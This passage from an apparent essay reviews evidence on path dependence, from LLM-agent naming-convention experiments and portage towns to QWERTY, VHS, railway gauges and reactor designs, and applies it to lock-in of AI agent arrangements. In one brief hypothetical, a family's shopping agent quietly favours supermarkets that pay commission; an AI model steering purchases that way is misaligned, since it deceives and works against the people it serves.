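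Players coordinated more slowly and less often when even a good match failed half the time. After several failures in a row, they tended to leave platforms that probably did match. Experience reduced these mistakes. Users of agents will often get this kind of unclear feedback. If an order of milk doesn't arrive, a family may not know whether to blame its agent, the shop or the protocol between them, so it may keep a bad arrangement or abandon a good one.

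All of these games involve two or four people who know exactly what each outcome pays and who finish within an hour or two. We can learn from the games where coordination fails, but not how long an arrangement would last among millions of households that don't know what the alternatives are worth.

### Conventions among language-model agents

Researchers can also experiment on AI agents directly. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired off 24 copies of a language model at random. In each meeting, each agent picked a name from a list of ten letters, gaining 100 points if the names matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered only their last five meetings, and their instructions didn't mention that they belonged to a group. Even so, the whole group settled on one name and then kept it.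 For three of the four models tested, the group reached agreement within 15 rounds.

Flint Ashery and colleagues next added agents that always used a rival name. The share of these agents needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the language model and on which name was in place. In one case the group dropped its convention without any outside pressure. For people, researchers usually put the tipping point at about 25%. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes a comparable experiment with ten groups of people, in which the committed minority made up between 15% and 35% of each group. A large enough minority can change a convention quickly. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports a run in which six committed agents among 24 overturned a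 convention in 162 interactions, or about 13 per agent.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found that the share of committed agents needed to change a group's word choice depends on the direction of the change. In groups running on a DeepSeek model, 3% of agents, if committed, could move everyone from one emotion word to another, but moving them back took more than 63%. Some changes could not be made directly with any number of committed agents, although switching to a third word first sometimes worked.

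This looks like extreme lock-in, since undoing a small push one way would take a majority. But it differs from path dependence because the agents had no switching costs, and the asymmetry came from how the model responded to what it remembered. Where the model strongly favours one word, the group ends up with that word almost wherever it starts. Someone who had tested the model could therefore predict the winning word, whereas Arthur's observer couldn't predict which technology would win. These conventions might also be less durable than they look, because the next generation of models may favour different words.

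How easily a convention can be overturned also depends on how agents are connected. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of up to 100,000 agents, using response patterns taken from four models. In the network with the most unequal connections, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% if they held the best-connected positions, 16% if they were scattered at random and 35% if they held the worst-connected positions. A registry or large shop that deals with nearly every agent would hold one of the best-connected positions, so it could probably change a convention that a much larger number of ordinary households could not.

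Stubborn minorities don't always win over other people or agents. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), agents exchanged opinions instead of matching names. Making 10% of them stubborn cut the rate of agreement from 90.7% to 16.7% for one small model but hardly moved the average opinion. If agents behaved this way over a payment standard, a determined minority could destroy the old standard without establishing a new one.

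*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) warns that social simulations with language models are still unreliable, because the models behave inconsistently and have biases of their own. This is a serious problem when the models stand in for people, but less so here, where the agents themselves are the subject. Still, thresholds vary so much between models that it would be unwise to apply any of these figures to a new model.

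The bigger limitation is that a name takes no effort to change, whereas real agents will have connections to shops, banks and stored records that depend on the convention. A fleet operator, on the other hand, can send all its agents an update instead of persuading them one meeting at a time. These experiments are therefore most relevant to personally owned agents, and to dealings between fleets, where nobody can issue the same instruction to both sides.

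### Towns that outlived their purpose

A laboratory experiment can't follow a market for a century, but sometimes the original reason for an early lead disappears while everything else stays in place. *Portage and Path Dependence* (Bleakley and Lin, 2012) examines such a case in American towns that grew up at rapids and falls, where traders had to unload their boats and carry their goods overland, which is known as portage. Ocean-going ships could sail up the James River in Virginia only as far as the falls, so tobacco growers from farther inland brought their crop there to meet them. Merchants and then financial services followed, and the place became Richmond.

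Canals, locks and railways made portage pointless during the nineteenth century. The average county at the falls still had 13.1% of the water-transport jobs along its river in 1880, but only 2.6% by 1930.

In the southeastern United States, many of these sites lie on the fall line, where rivers drop from the hills to the coastal plain. Bleakley and Lin compared places where a river crosses the fall line with other places in the same river basins, controlling for the separate effects of being near a river and near the fall line. The land is otherwise similar, so if the crossings are still more densely populated, the likely reason is an advantage that no longer exists.

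In 2000, census tracts within 15 miles of a portage site had about three times the population density of comparable tracts, and for counties the ratio was about two and a half. Satellite images showed about two-thirds more light at night near portage sites. (Bleakley and Lin describe these differences as ranging from 50% to 110%, but they read the logarithms in their estimates directly as percentages, which understates large differences.) The density advantage also grew after portage ended. Relative to other counties, density near portage sites was nearly 60% higher in 1950–2000 than in 1790–1870.

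Old buildings don't seem to explain this. Little of today's housing dates from the portage era, and the share is smaller at portage sites than elsewhere. Bleakley and Lin also found no unusual housing density or prices at portage sites compared with equally crowded places. They concluded that people and firms want to be near one another, and that an existing town determines where they gather. They could not rule out the influence of a large, durable asset that they hadn't measured.

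This is probably the best evidence that an early lead can survive the replacement of nearly everything physical that supported it, as an agent architecture's lead would have to. But the comparison is limited because a town can't move and most families live in only one, whereas a family can run two agents side by side or copy an agent's memory to another machine in minutes. The closest equivalent of a town is a shared payment scheme or registry, which shops and agents join because others already have.

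### Cities that came back

If early events determine where cities are, a big enough shock should be able to move them. Donald Davis and David Weinstein tested this in 2002 by studying the Allied bombing of Japan. Lin and Rauch (2020) recount in *What Future for History Dependence in Spatial Economics?* that Japanese cities, including Hiroshima and Nagasaki, soon returned to their earlier growth paths, and even their mix of industries recovered. Davis and Weinstein concluded that natural advantages mostly determine the size and location of cities. The relative sizes of Japanese settlements had been fairly stable for 8,000 years, but Davis and Weinstein pointed out that this alone doesn't demonstrate path dependence, because people would keep settling on a good natural site.

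The two findings are easier to reconcile because the shocks differed. Bombing destroyed buildings and killed or drove out residents but left each site's natural advantages intact, while the end of portage removed a natural advantage but left the buildings and residents in place. People may also have returned to Hiroshima because they expected others to return, the same kind of coordination that Bleakley and Lin found at the falls. Lin and Rauch add that few researchers have examined how much governments contributed to such recoveries.

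Terrain may also affect how much history matters, because history has more influence when the alternatives are close. Bleakley and Lin suggest that Japan's mountains and coasts make some sites far better than others, while much of the American South and Midwest offers many similar ones. If this applies to agents, an early lead could decide between fleets and personal ownership when they work about equally well, but lock-in would then do little harm. An early lead would not decide between them if one were far better.

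Lin and Rauch describe how cities in England collapsed after the Western Roman Empire fell, while those in France remained inhabited. When trade by river and sea later became more important, English towns grew up again near navigable water, while French towns stayed on their Roman sites and grew less. Continuity seems to have kept French towns in worse locations, which English towns avoided only because the Roman cities there had collapsed.

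Lin and Rauch also cite a study of airports, which resemble a registry more than cities do. When Germany was divided after the Second World War, its main air hub moved from Berlin to Frankfurt, and it didn't move back after reunification. The temporary shock had a lasting effect partly because hubs are expensive to build. Across the literature, Lin and Rauch find that temporary shocks seldom change the relative sizes of whole cities, but more often change where an industry settles or which neighbourhoods are rich.

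### Slow fading and permanent dependence

In *Persistence and Path Dependence in the Spatial Economy*, Allen and Donaldson distinguish persistence, in which the effect of a past shock fades slowly and can take more than a century to disappear, from path dependence, in which it never fully disappears. They estimated a model of American geography with data from 1800 to 2000. Small, temporary shocks in the model had effects that lasted for centuries, and over much of the range of plausible estimates, some effects were permanent and changed overall welfare considerably. This could happen even when the economy had only one possible equilibrium path given its history.

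Suppose an early start raises fleets' market share by 30 percentage points, and this excess shrinks by 2% a year. About 16 points would remain after 30 years, and only 4 after a century. Anyone planning for the next 30 years could hardly distinguish this from permanent dependence. Over decades, the rate of fading matters more than whether the effect ever reaches zero. Nobody knows that rate for agents, and the American estimates come from places where people relocate and buildings are replaced slowly.

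### The electric car and the late grid

Early leads can also depend on when some other technology arrives. Taalbi and Nielsen (2021) recount in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption of electric and gasoline cars* that gasoline, electric and steam cars were equal contenders in the United States in 1900, but gasoline dominated within ten years. Drawing on data on more than 36,000 American car models from 1895 to 1942, they argue that electric cars lost because too few people had access to electricity, not because the cars were inferior, as people often assume. In their account for Scientific American, electric cars cost more but were not expensive for their performance, and in the 1910s they averaged about 90 miles on a charge.

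Taalbi and Nielsen also estimated that if the grid had developed twenty years earlier, electric cars might have taken 68% to 79% of the market (LSE, *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, 2021). This is a statistical counterfactual, so it is weaker evidence than the portage towns. It also explains how gasoline got ahead better than it explains why gasoline stayed ahead. Electric cars didn't recover for the rest of the century, even after the grid spread. By then gasoline had filling stations, mechanics and long manufacturing experience, the kinds of increasing returns that Hossain and Morgan's experiment left out.

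Personally owned agents depend on infrastructure in much the same way. They need affordable computers that can run a capable model, and shops that accept agents without a large company behind them. Both may well arrive, but if they come ten years after shops have built their checkouts around a few companies' fleets, owned agents could be as good as fleet agents and still have few places to shop.

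## The disputed cases of the QWERTY keyboard and the videocassette

The gasoline car stayed ahead for a century, but it also kept improving, so its success is weak evidence that people can get stuck with something worse. Economists who believe this happens have usually cited QWERTY, the keyboard layout named after its first six letters, and VHS, the videocassette format that beat Sony's Betamax.

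Arguments about these cases tend to conflate four claims: that early events shaped the outcome, that the outcome is worse than an alternative, that somebody could have corrected it at a profit, and that nobody can change it now. Early events can matter even if the other three claims are false. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* points out that a standard can persist without being inferior, because a network is hard to leave even when the rival product is just as good.

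### How typists settled the keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) tells the story that made QWERTY famous among economists. In 1867 Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a writing machine. Its typebars, the metal arms that carried the letters, jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. Over the next six years Sholes improved the machine and rearranged its alphabetical keyboard to reduce the jams. Remington, an arms manufacturer, took over production in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout. The machine cost $125 and sold badly. There were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s.

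Typewriter makers were already finding ways to avoid the jams. Hammond and Blickensderfer sold successful machines that had no typebars. These came with the "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of such machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

David attributes QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and was taught on Remington's layout from the start. People who wanted office work learned the layout that most offices had, and offices bought machines that trained typists could use. Employers had little reason to teach another layout, since a typist could take the skill to a different firm. Manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists because changing the keys on a machine was becoming cheaper, while relearning them was not becoming any easier.

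August Dvorak met the same obstacles when he and W. L. Dealey patented a new keyboard in the 1930s. Its users later held most of the world's speed-typing records. David also cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which efficiency gains paid for retraining within ten days. He concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

### What the critics refuted

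*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's keyboard. It first examined the tests behind the Dvorak keyboard's reputation, which were doubtful. One of them, a Navy study, reported that retrained typists improved eleven times as fast on Dvorak's keyboard as on the standard one. According to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025), Dvorak conducted and wrote up that study himself, as a lieutenant commander, and stood to earn licence fees if the Navy adopted his design.

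A later retraining study reached the opposite conclusion. In 1956 Earl Strong tested 20 typists for the General Services Administration, which equips US government offices. Those using Dvorak's keyboard made more errors than those using the standard one, and Strong advised the government not to switch. Twenty typists is a small sample, a weakness that Galbraith and Kay criticise in other early studies. Still, experiments of this kind support Liebowitz and Margolis's view that retraining typists who already knew QWERTY would never pay.

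They also cited three ergonomic studies, which put Dvorak's speed advantage at 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. In an advertisement that David quoted, Apple had promised 20–40%. Puffert reports that Donald Norman, a leading authority on ergonomics, estimates that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than Dvorak's keyboard and other alternatives.

The difference between a 2% and a 10% speed gain matters to a typist deciding whether to retrain. Suppose, for illustration, that learning the new layout takes 100 hours. If it makes them 2% faster, they need about 5,100 hours of typing to get that time back, or ten years at two hours each working day. If it makes them 10% faster, they need about 1,100 hours, or a little over two years. A full-time typist early in their career might retrain for a 10% gain, but hardly anyone would do it for 2%.

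Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, thought even the small figures favoured David, because in an ordinary competitive market a product that is 5% better should eventually beat its rival unless something blocks it. This is a fair point about persistence, but those figures imply a much smaller loss than David had claimed.

Liebowitz and Margolis then disputed the popular account that QWERTY triumphed because one of its typists won a famous race. They showed that typists on other keyboards won other well-known contests, so a single race could hardly have decided the matter. But according to Puffert, David had given the race only a modest role. It helped to prove that eight-finger touch typing worked, and at the time schools taught that method only on QWERTY.

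Typing schools are central to David's explanation, but Liebowitz and Margolis never really dealt with them. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) recounts their complaint that he had used a "sterile model of competition" with little room for entrepreneurs, guarantees, rentals or advertising. In their view, a company with a better keyboard could have trained typists for the offices that bought its machines. That is possible, but they gave no evidence that any company did so while QWERTY was taking over. They also inferred that, because manufacturers competed fiercely and chose QWERTY, it must have been the most effective layout. But manufacturers would have made the same choice if customers wanted the layout that typists already knew.

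The critics therefore disposed of the claim that QWERTY is dramatically worse, while leaving David's account of how it won mostly intact.

### Would QWERTY win again?

Neil Kay, an economist at the University of Strathclyde, later challenged the part of David's account that the critics had neglected. In a 2013 article, *Rerun the Tape of History and QWERTY Always Wins*, he argued that the layout was clever engineering and owed nothing to luck.

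In Sholes's machine the typebars hung in a circle, and neighboring typebars were the most likely to jam. There were too few spare positions to separate all the letters. Kay noticed that the letters left next to each other, such as H and N, rarely follow one another in English. To test this, he counted how often such pairs occur in Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words. His summary of the experiment in *QWERTY and the search for optimality* gives 146 cases for QWERTY and 2,358 for Dvorak's layout, had it been used on the same machine.

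In a reply to the article, Stephen Margolis suggested trying the method on the European versions of the keyboard. Kay did this in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* and found that each version suited its own language. In an Italian novel, for example, the pairs affected by the change of layout occurred 3,375 times with QWERTY and almost never with the Italian keyboard.

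Spanish is the exception, and it supports David's argument better than much of the evidence he offered himself. The equivalent pairs occurred 1,330 times in a Spanish novel with QWERTY and never with the French layout, yet Spanish-speaking countries use QWERTY. Kay tentatively suggests that manufacturers thought the market too small to justify another version, and that American exporters then won it. If so, a layout designed for English became the standard for Spanish, which it suited badly, because American exporters were supplying the typewriters at the time.

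Kay's counts make it hard to call the original design an accident. But they don't show what would happen if history were rerun, because Dvorak's keyboard wasn't available in the 1890s. The Ideal keyboard was available then, on machines with no typebars to jam, so avoiding jams can't explain why the makers of those machines switched to QWERTY.

Kay also concedes much of David's case for the period after 1897, when Underwood introduced a typewriter that let typists see what they were typing. Its typebars were arranged differently, which ruined the advantage that Sholes had designed into QWERTY, and typists had trouble with jams for much of the twentieth century. Dvorak's layout would have jammed less on these machines. Kay accepts that Underwood still adopted QWERTY because the forces that David and Arthur described had already locked it in. In 2011 Kay had presented similar evidence as strong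 support for their account.

Arthur replied to Kay that the correct question is whether markets can lock in to inferior outcomes (quoted at length in His Story Is Bunk's *In the Church of Path Dependence* (2013)). Puffert, who was David's research assistant on the original article, says that market failure was never the main concern of those who stress path dependence. It is not surprising that critics answered a claim some of path dependence's defenders say they never made, since the defenders themselves disagree about what QWERTY was meant to prove.

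### How Betamax lost its head start

Arthur used the videocassette in 1990 to illustrate how a market with increasing returns can tip. In his account, VHS and Betamax appeared at about the same time and had roughly equal shares. Luck and corporate manoeuvring then put VHS slightly ahead. Rental shops stocked more films for the format with more users, new buyers chose the format with more films, and VHS took nearly the whole market. Arthur added that if Betamax was technically superior, as people thought, the market had not made the best choice.

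Betamax had a head start. Sony began selling it in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for about two years, as Liebowitz and Margolis recount. VHS, developed by the Japanese company JVC, reached American shops in the summer of 1977 under the RCA brand and was outselling Betamax within months. By mid-1979 it led by more than two to one. Betamax had 12% of the world market by 1983, and a year later every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS.

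Liebowitz and Margolis attribute VHS's win over Betamax to playing time. Sony had made its cassette the size of a paperback so that people could carry it easily, which limited the first version to one hour. JVC chose a larger cassette that held two hours, enough for most films. RCA wanted a machine that could record a whole football game, and within six weeks Matsushita, JVC's parent company, had built one that ran for four hours. Sony kept extending Betamax's playing time, but when it reached five hours, VHS reached eight. Prices can't explain the outcome, because each side quickly matched the other's cuts.

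VHS was already well ahead of Betamax by the time rentals became important, so the rental market could not have given it its lead. Michael Cusumano and two co-authors established this in a 1992 study that Puffert summarises. Arthur's mechanism was still real, and it explains why Sony eventually had to abandon Betamax instead of keeping it as a smaller alternative.

Cusumano and his co-authors believed that increasing returns had played a role earlier, in a different form. Manufacturers and distributors backed VHS partly because they saw others doing so and expected it to become the standard. One of the co-authors, Richard Rosenbloom, told Puffert that these firms had foreseen a market for recorded films. The prospect of rentals may therefore have helped VHS before many rental shops existed. The study also credits JVC with sharing its format with several major competitors and building up production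 quickly. Sony had offered Betamax to Matsushita and JVC before launching it, but failed to persuade them to adopt it.

How long the advantage in playing time mattered determines whether this was path dependence. Puffert thinks it may have been temporary, since Betamax could soon record a football game too, though VHS had its lead by then. Liebowitz replied in 2002 that the larger cassette was a permanent advantage, because it allowed the tape to run faster for a recording of any given length, which improves the picture. He is right, but he and Margolis had earlier conceded that staying with Betamax might have done no great harm, because its tapes ran for up to five hours by the early 1980s. So for most households, the difference in playing time that decided the contest became much less important within a few years.

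In Liebowitz and Margolis's favour, VHS also overtook Betamax in Europe and Japan. If chance had decided the outcome, one might expect different formats to win in different places. But the three markets were not fully independent trials, since the same companies were competing in all of them.

The belief that Betamax had the better picture has little support. Liebowitz and Margolis cite technical experts who rejected it, along with four reviews in *Consumer Reports*. VHS came out ahead on picture quality in two of the reviews, Betamax came out ahead in one, and the fourth found no difference. Betamax survived as an expensive format for enthusiasts, which may have later improved its reputation.

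### Verdicts on the four claims

| | QWERTY | VHS |
|---|---|---|
| Early events shaped the outcome | Yes, especially its survival on later machines | Partly: growing support finished off Betamax, but playing time and alliances put VHS ahead |
| The outcome is inferior | Probably, by 2–10% for skilled typists | No good evidence |
| Somebody could have corrected it at a profit | Not shown | No known mistake to correct |
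| Nobody can change it now | False for individuals; unlikely to change for everyone | False |

The claim about profit is the one that would challenge believers in markets, and David's ten-day figure would have established it. Without that figure, little evidence for the claim remains. Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, faulted a later defence of David for not showing that anyone could have remedied the mistake in advance. The relevant alternative in the 1890s was the Ideal keyboard, but the typing tests in this dispute mostly compare QWERTY with Dvorak's keyboard.

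The economist Brad DeLong used the critics' doubts as evidence against them, in a passage that His Story Is Bunk reprints. If nobody knows which keyboard is better after more than a hundred years, he argued, the market has failed to collect information that any sensible system for choosing standards would have collected. A large, fair trial would certainly have cost little compared with the value of the time people spend typing. But a company would pay for one only if it could profit from the result, and it would have trouble charging for a layout that few existing typists would find worth learning. DeLong is right that this information is missing, but its absence does not prove that QWERTY was a costly mistake.

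Galbraith and Kay argue that QWERTY is not locked in at all, because software now lets people rearrange the keys on almost any computer and very few switch to another layout. They also cite a study of 168,000 volunteers in which the largest of eight groups typed slowly and carefully, and they argue that a faster layout would hardly help such people. Both points count against the idea that QWERTY does serious harm. They are weaker evidence against lock-in, because typists would still have to learn the new layout after software rearranged the keys. David mentioned in 1985 that the Apple IIc came with a switch for Dvorak's layout, and he doubted people would use it often.

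Habit alone can't explain why people still use QWERTY, because children start without the habit. Digitopoly's *Vox gets QWERTY wrong* (2017) asks why the layout persists when there are no more typewriters or typing schools. Part of the reason is probably that school and office keyboards are still labelled in QWERTY, and teachers and parents know no other layout. Few people want to learn a layout that the next computer they use may not have. Each generation therefore passes QWERTY to the next, even though anyone can switch with some practice.

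VHS lasted a much shorter time. It was secure against Betamax, a similar product, because a household could not sensibly go back once shops had stopped stocking Betamax tapes. But the next generation of technology, the DVD, was enough of an improvement that people bought new players and gradually replaced their films.

### Citing these cases in arguments about AI agents

QWERTY is evidence that an arrangement may outlast the machines it was designed for by more than a century, but not that society could get stuck with an architecture for agents that is much worse than the alternatives. The loss from QWERTY may have persisted partly because it is so small, and families would have a stronger reason to switch from an architecture that served them much worse.

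That reassurance depends on people noticing the loss. Typing speed is easy to measure, yet estimates of Dvorak's advantage still range from 2% to 10%. A family would find it much harder to discover that its shopping agent favours supermarkets that pay commission, so a larger loss could go unnoticed.

The evidence against Dvorak's keyboard in Liebowitz and Margolis concerns how good the keyboard is. It leaves open whether early choices persist, although people who think lock-in is a myth often cite it. David's point that typewriter makers redesigned their machines around typists, because the typists were harder to change, is probably more useful here. A company with a better agent may likewise have to fit it to existing checkouts, contracts and habits, so the models could improve quickly while these stay the same. Agents, unlike typists, can learn new rules almost at once, which should make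 the technical side of a change easier than it was for keyboards.

The history of VHS shows that an early sales lead may not last. Sony's Betamax had a two-year lead, a famous brand and a working product, but it lost because VHS offered something customers wanted more while most households had yet to buy a recorder. Today's leading agents are in a similar position, since most families haven't chosen one. A better sign of lock-in would be other businesses committing to one arrangement, as rental shops did with VHS. For agents, that would mean shops and banks accepting only those from certain companies.

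A company that operates a fleet of AI agents can change how they work or switch them off. Neither disputed case involves a company with this kind of control after the sale. JVC could not change how a household's recorder worked, and nobody can switch off the QWERTY layout. Even if Liebowitz and Margolis are right about both cases, their evidence concerns how well products work, and it can't settle whether families could take back control from a company that operates their agents.

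## Railway gauges, coal wagons and nuclear reactors

The world settled on QWERTY and VHS only once each, so nobody can check whether a second try would have ended differently. But railway builders chose a gauge many times, in different countries and under different owners. *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (Puffert, 2001) uses these repeated choices to separate the effects of early accidents from those of deliberate planning. The choices also show why some places could change gauge later cheaply, while others paid heavily or never managed it.

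### How a mining gauge spread

George Stephenson became engine-wright at Killingworth colliery in 1812, as *The Rail Revolution* (2022) recounts. Coal lines in that district had rails 4 feet 8 inches apart. When he built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, he used that width plus half an inch to give the wheels more room. A rival team had wanted to put the rails 5 feet 6 inches apart.

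Lines that branched off the Liverpool and Manchester used its gauge so they could exchange trains with it. Stephenson and his protégés took the gauge to other regions, other engineers copied it as best practice, and for a while Parliament wrote it into the acts that authorised new railways. Stephenson introduced it to Belgium. In some other countries, engineers laid track to fit British locomotives.

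From the mid-1830s, many engineers wanted more space between the rails, for more powerful engines and a smoother ride. A few short British lines chose 5 feet or 5 feet 6 inches because they expected to remain isolated, but they converted as soon as the Stephenson network reached them. A railway that can't exchange trains with its neighbours loses traffic, so an engineer could be right about the best width and still lose money by using it. Many engineers still prefer a broader gauge, though they don't think the present one wastes much. The president of the Burlington Northern, an American railway, wrote in 1978 that if the industry could start again, it would probably set the rails at least 6 feet apart.

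The differences between regions did far more harm. By the 1860s the United States was divided into nine regions, each with a different gauge from its neighbours. In the 1850s every break in gauge delayed freight by a full day while workers moved it to another train. Railways later used steam hoists to lift each car off its wheels and set it on wheels of the other gauge. The mismatched cars damaged the track, had to run slowly and sometimes tipped over on curves.

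### Thirteen thousand miles in two days

By the early 1880s, about 95% of the track in most other parts of the country was compatible with Stephenson's gauge, but three-quarters of the track in the South was 5 feet wide. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) describes how the South converted. Two lines to the Midwest switched on their own in 1881 and 1885, which put pressure on the rest. In July 1885 the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, a price-fixing cartel of nearly all the region's major carriers, decided that its railways would convert too. The next February it set the date and chose a gauge of 4 feet 9 inches, which matched the Pennsylvania Railroad, an important connection, and was close enough to the standard for the same trains to use both.

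The crews did as much as they could in advance, as *The Days They Changed the Gauge* explains. Only one rail had to move, by three inches, so they hammered in the inside spikes for its new position and pulled out some of the old ones. New locomotives had dish-shaped wheels that workers could turn round on the axle to fit the new gauge. Teams with lathes waited at points across the South to shorten the axles of everything else. Traffic stopped on the evening of 30 May 1886, and within two days trains were running again on 13,000 miles of converted track.

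Gross estimates the total cost at $1.2 million or more, roughly $90 a mile. The Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific railway spent about 1.6 times what breaks in gauge had directly cost it the previous year, so it could expect to recover the money in less than two years.

The South waited twenty years after the Civil War to convert, which is odd if conversion was such a bargain. Gross explains the delay with a model of two railways laid end to end, one at the border of the region and one farther in. If the border railway converts alone, the break in gauge just moves to the other end of its line. If the inner railway converts alone, freight has to cross two breaks instead of one. Both do better if they convert together, but neither wants to convert alone.

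The cartel gave the railways a place to agree on conversion and a reason to pay for it. If competing routes had all converted and then competed on price, they would have passed the savings on to their customers and never recovered the cost. Gross accepts that the South might have converted eventually without a cartel, though later and more slowly. This seems right, because other North American regions had already converted through leases, mergers and private deals.

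To measure the effects, Gross compared railways with steamships, which bypassed the breaks in gauge, on 52 routes from northern ports to southern towns. On the shortest quarter of these routes, where a break accounted for more of the total cost, the railways' share of freight rose from 40% to 56%. On the longest quarter, it fell from 23% to 19%, a change small enough to be due to chance. But total shipments grew no faster on short routes than on long ones, and the cartel left almost all its prices unchanged.

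Most of the gain seems to have gone to the railways. Shares in the Louisville & Nashville, the South's largest railway, rose 17 percentage points more than market movements would have implied over the two months around the conversion. *The Ties that Bind* (Gross, 2017), an earlier version of the study, estimated that competition between carriers would have lowered freight rates by about 10% and raised shipments by about 9%. The data cover only four years after the conversion, so trade may have needed longer to respond.

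The 2017 version also presents the episode as a challenge to Liebowitz and Margolis, who doubted that market failure often causes lock-in. Puffert sees conversions like this one as the profitable corrections Liebowitz and Margolis would expect, and blames the original differences on builders who couldn't foresee long-distance rail traffic. Both sides have a point, because the railways did correct the problem, but it took them decades, and the South did it through a kind of cartel that Congress outlawed four years later.

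### Where the differences lasted

Britain's Great Western Railway kept its own gauge for more than fifty years. Its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, laid the rails 7 feet apart because he thought railway technology needed the space and that the company's district would exchange little traffic with others. By 1845 the breaks in gauge had become a public scandal, and Parliament restricted the broad gauge to the Great Western's own system. The company added a third rail on its main routes so that trains of both gauges could use them. Converting was also harder than in America. Most of the Great Western's rails lay on long timbers buried in the ground, while American rails were usually spiked onto wooden cross ties and were easy to shift sideways. The company began converting in 1868 and finished in 1892.

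Elsewhere, timing mattered a great deal. The Netherlands and the German state of Baden gave up their broad gauges in the 1850s, before their networks had grown large. Spain had little reason to do the same because it exchanged little traffic with the rest of Europe. By the time European integration made its gauge a serious nuisance, conversion would have cost an estimated $5 billion. As of 2001, whenever Spain repaired a line, it laid concrete cross ties that fit either gauge to make a later change cheaper. It had also built its high-speed lines to Stephenson's gauge, which created a break of gauge within the country. India still used two gauges extensively in 2001 and had only recently made much progress in reducing the century-old difference.

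Australia came close to avoiding the problem. In the early 1850s New South Wales chose 5 feet 3 inches and persuaded Victoria and South Australia to do the same. It then appointed a new chief engineer, who preferred Stephenson's gauge, and switched to that. Victoria, which had already ordered equipment, appealed to the British colonial administration, which refused to interfere. Restoring a common gauge would have cost at most £20,000 in 1853. While the governments argued over how to divide the cost, the estimate rose to £2.4 million by 1897 and £12.1 million by 1913, more than 600 times the 1853 figure.

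Australia built a national network linking its state capitals only between 1957 and 1982. Puffert considers the country the clearest institutional failure in the history of gauge, and the institutions at fault were governments. A private railway could buy its neighbour and convert it, but New South Wales could hardly take over Victoria's railways in the same way.

### Coal wagons that nobody could afford to replace

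In 1915 the economist Thorstein Veblen ridiculed the "silly little bobtailed" wagons that carried Britain's coal. He thought the country was stuck with them because it had built its terminals, tracks and sidings around them. But in 1997 Va Nee Van Vleck argued that small loads suited local coal merchants and other users because they could order coal as they needed it and avoid the expensive road haulage that bigger wagons would have required.

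Peter Scott, an economic historian, disagreed in *The efficiency of Britain's silly little bobtailed coal wagons* (1999) and *Path dependence and Britain's "coal wagon problem"* (2001). According to Puffert's summary of the evidence, few coal users benefited from small deliveries, and the wagons had antiquated brakes, were in poor condition and belonged to a great many owners. Scott estimated that investing in modern, larger wagons owned by the railways would have cut railway operating costs by about 56% and earned a social return of about 24%, counting everyone's costs and benefits.

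Van Vleck's estimate of the possible savings was smaller than Scott's, mainly because she assumed that the same owners would keep control of the wagons under the same regulations. They were partly answering different questions, because Scott asked what the country would have saved by changing that system as well as using larger wagons.

Collieries and other coal businesses owned many of the wagons. In the mid-nineteenth century this had suited the railways too, and the law protected wagon owners from exploitation by the railways. By the early twentieth century, the same protections meant that a railway had to either haul even decrepit wagons at set rates or pay their owners heavy compensation. A railway that bought better wagons would also have saved little until most of the old ones were gone. An investment that would have returned 24% to the country was therefore unprofitable for the railways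 that would have had to make it. The small wagons were replaced soon after the government nationalised the railways and the collieries following the Second World War.

Puffert thinks the case appears to pass Liebowitz and Margolis's test of remediability, but notes that Scott didn't estimate what it would have cost to change the law. That figure can't be worked out from nationalisation, which reorganised two whole industries, with the wagons only a small part. Still, a 24% return would have left a lot of money to buy out the wagon owners. If Scott's estimates are roughly right, this is a much better candidate for a remediable mistake than QWERTY.

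### Reactors and the designs that fell behind

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the core and slows the neutrons. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan 1990) argued that this design won because it was adopted early and developed heavily, even though experts considered it inferior. As Puffert recounts, American engineers adapted it from the reactors in nuclear submarines. During the Cold War, the US government cared more about demonstrating a peaceful use of nuclear technology quickly than about finding the most efficient reactor. Each new plant then gave engineers more experience with light water, which made it the sensible choice for the next one.

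Reactors don't have to match one another as railway tracks do, so a power company could buy a different design without waiting for anyone else. The obstacle was that the industry had less experience with the alternatives. Cowan's claim that light water is inferior therefore depends on how good the other designs would have become with equal development. Cowan gave scientific and engineering reasons to think some would have been better, but nobody has built enough of them to find out.

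One alternative, the gas-graphite reactor, did get a serious trial. It uses gas for cooling and graphite to slow the neutrons. Bupp and Derian, quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, describe a 15-year effort by Britain and France to make it the basis of the world's nuclear programmes. France sold the last one to Spain in 1967, and ten years later no manufacturer offered them.

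Nuclear Engineering International adds that in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate. This doesn't fit a simple account in which the early leader wins. It fits Cowan's account better, since light water had a different head start, from the submarine programme, and the magazine agrees that factors outside the technology largely drove the choice. The history is good evidence that government money and accumulated experience can decide between designs, but weak evidence that the world chose the wrong design.

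### What makes reversal cheap or expensive

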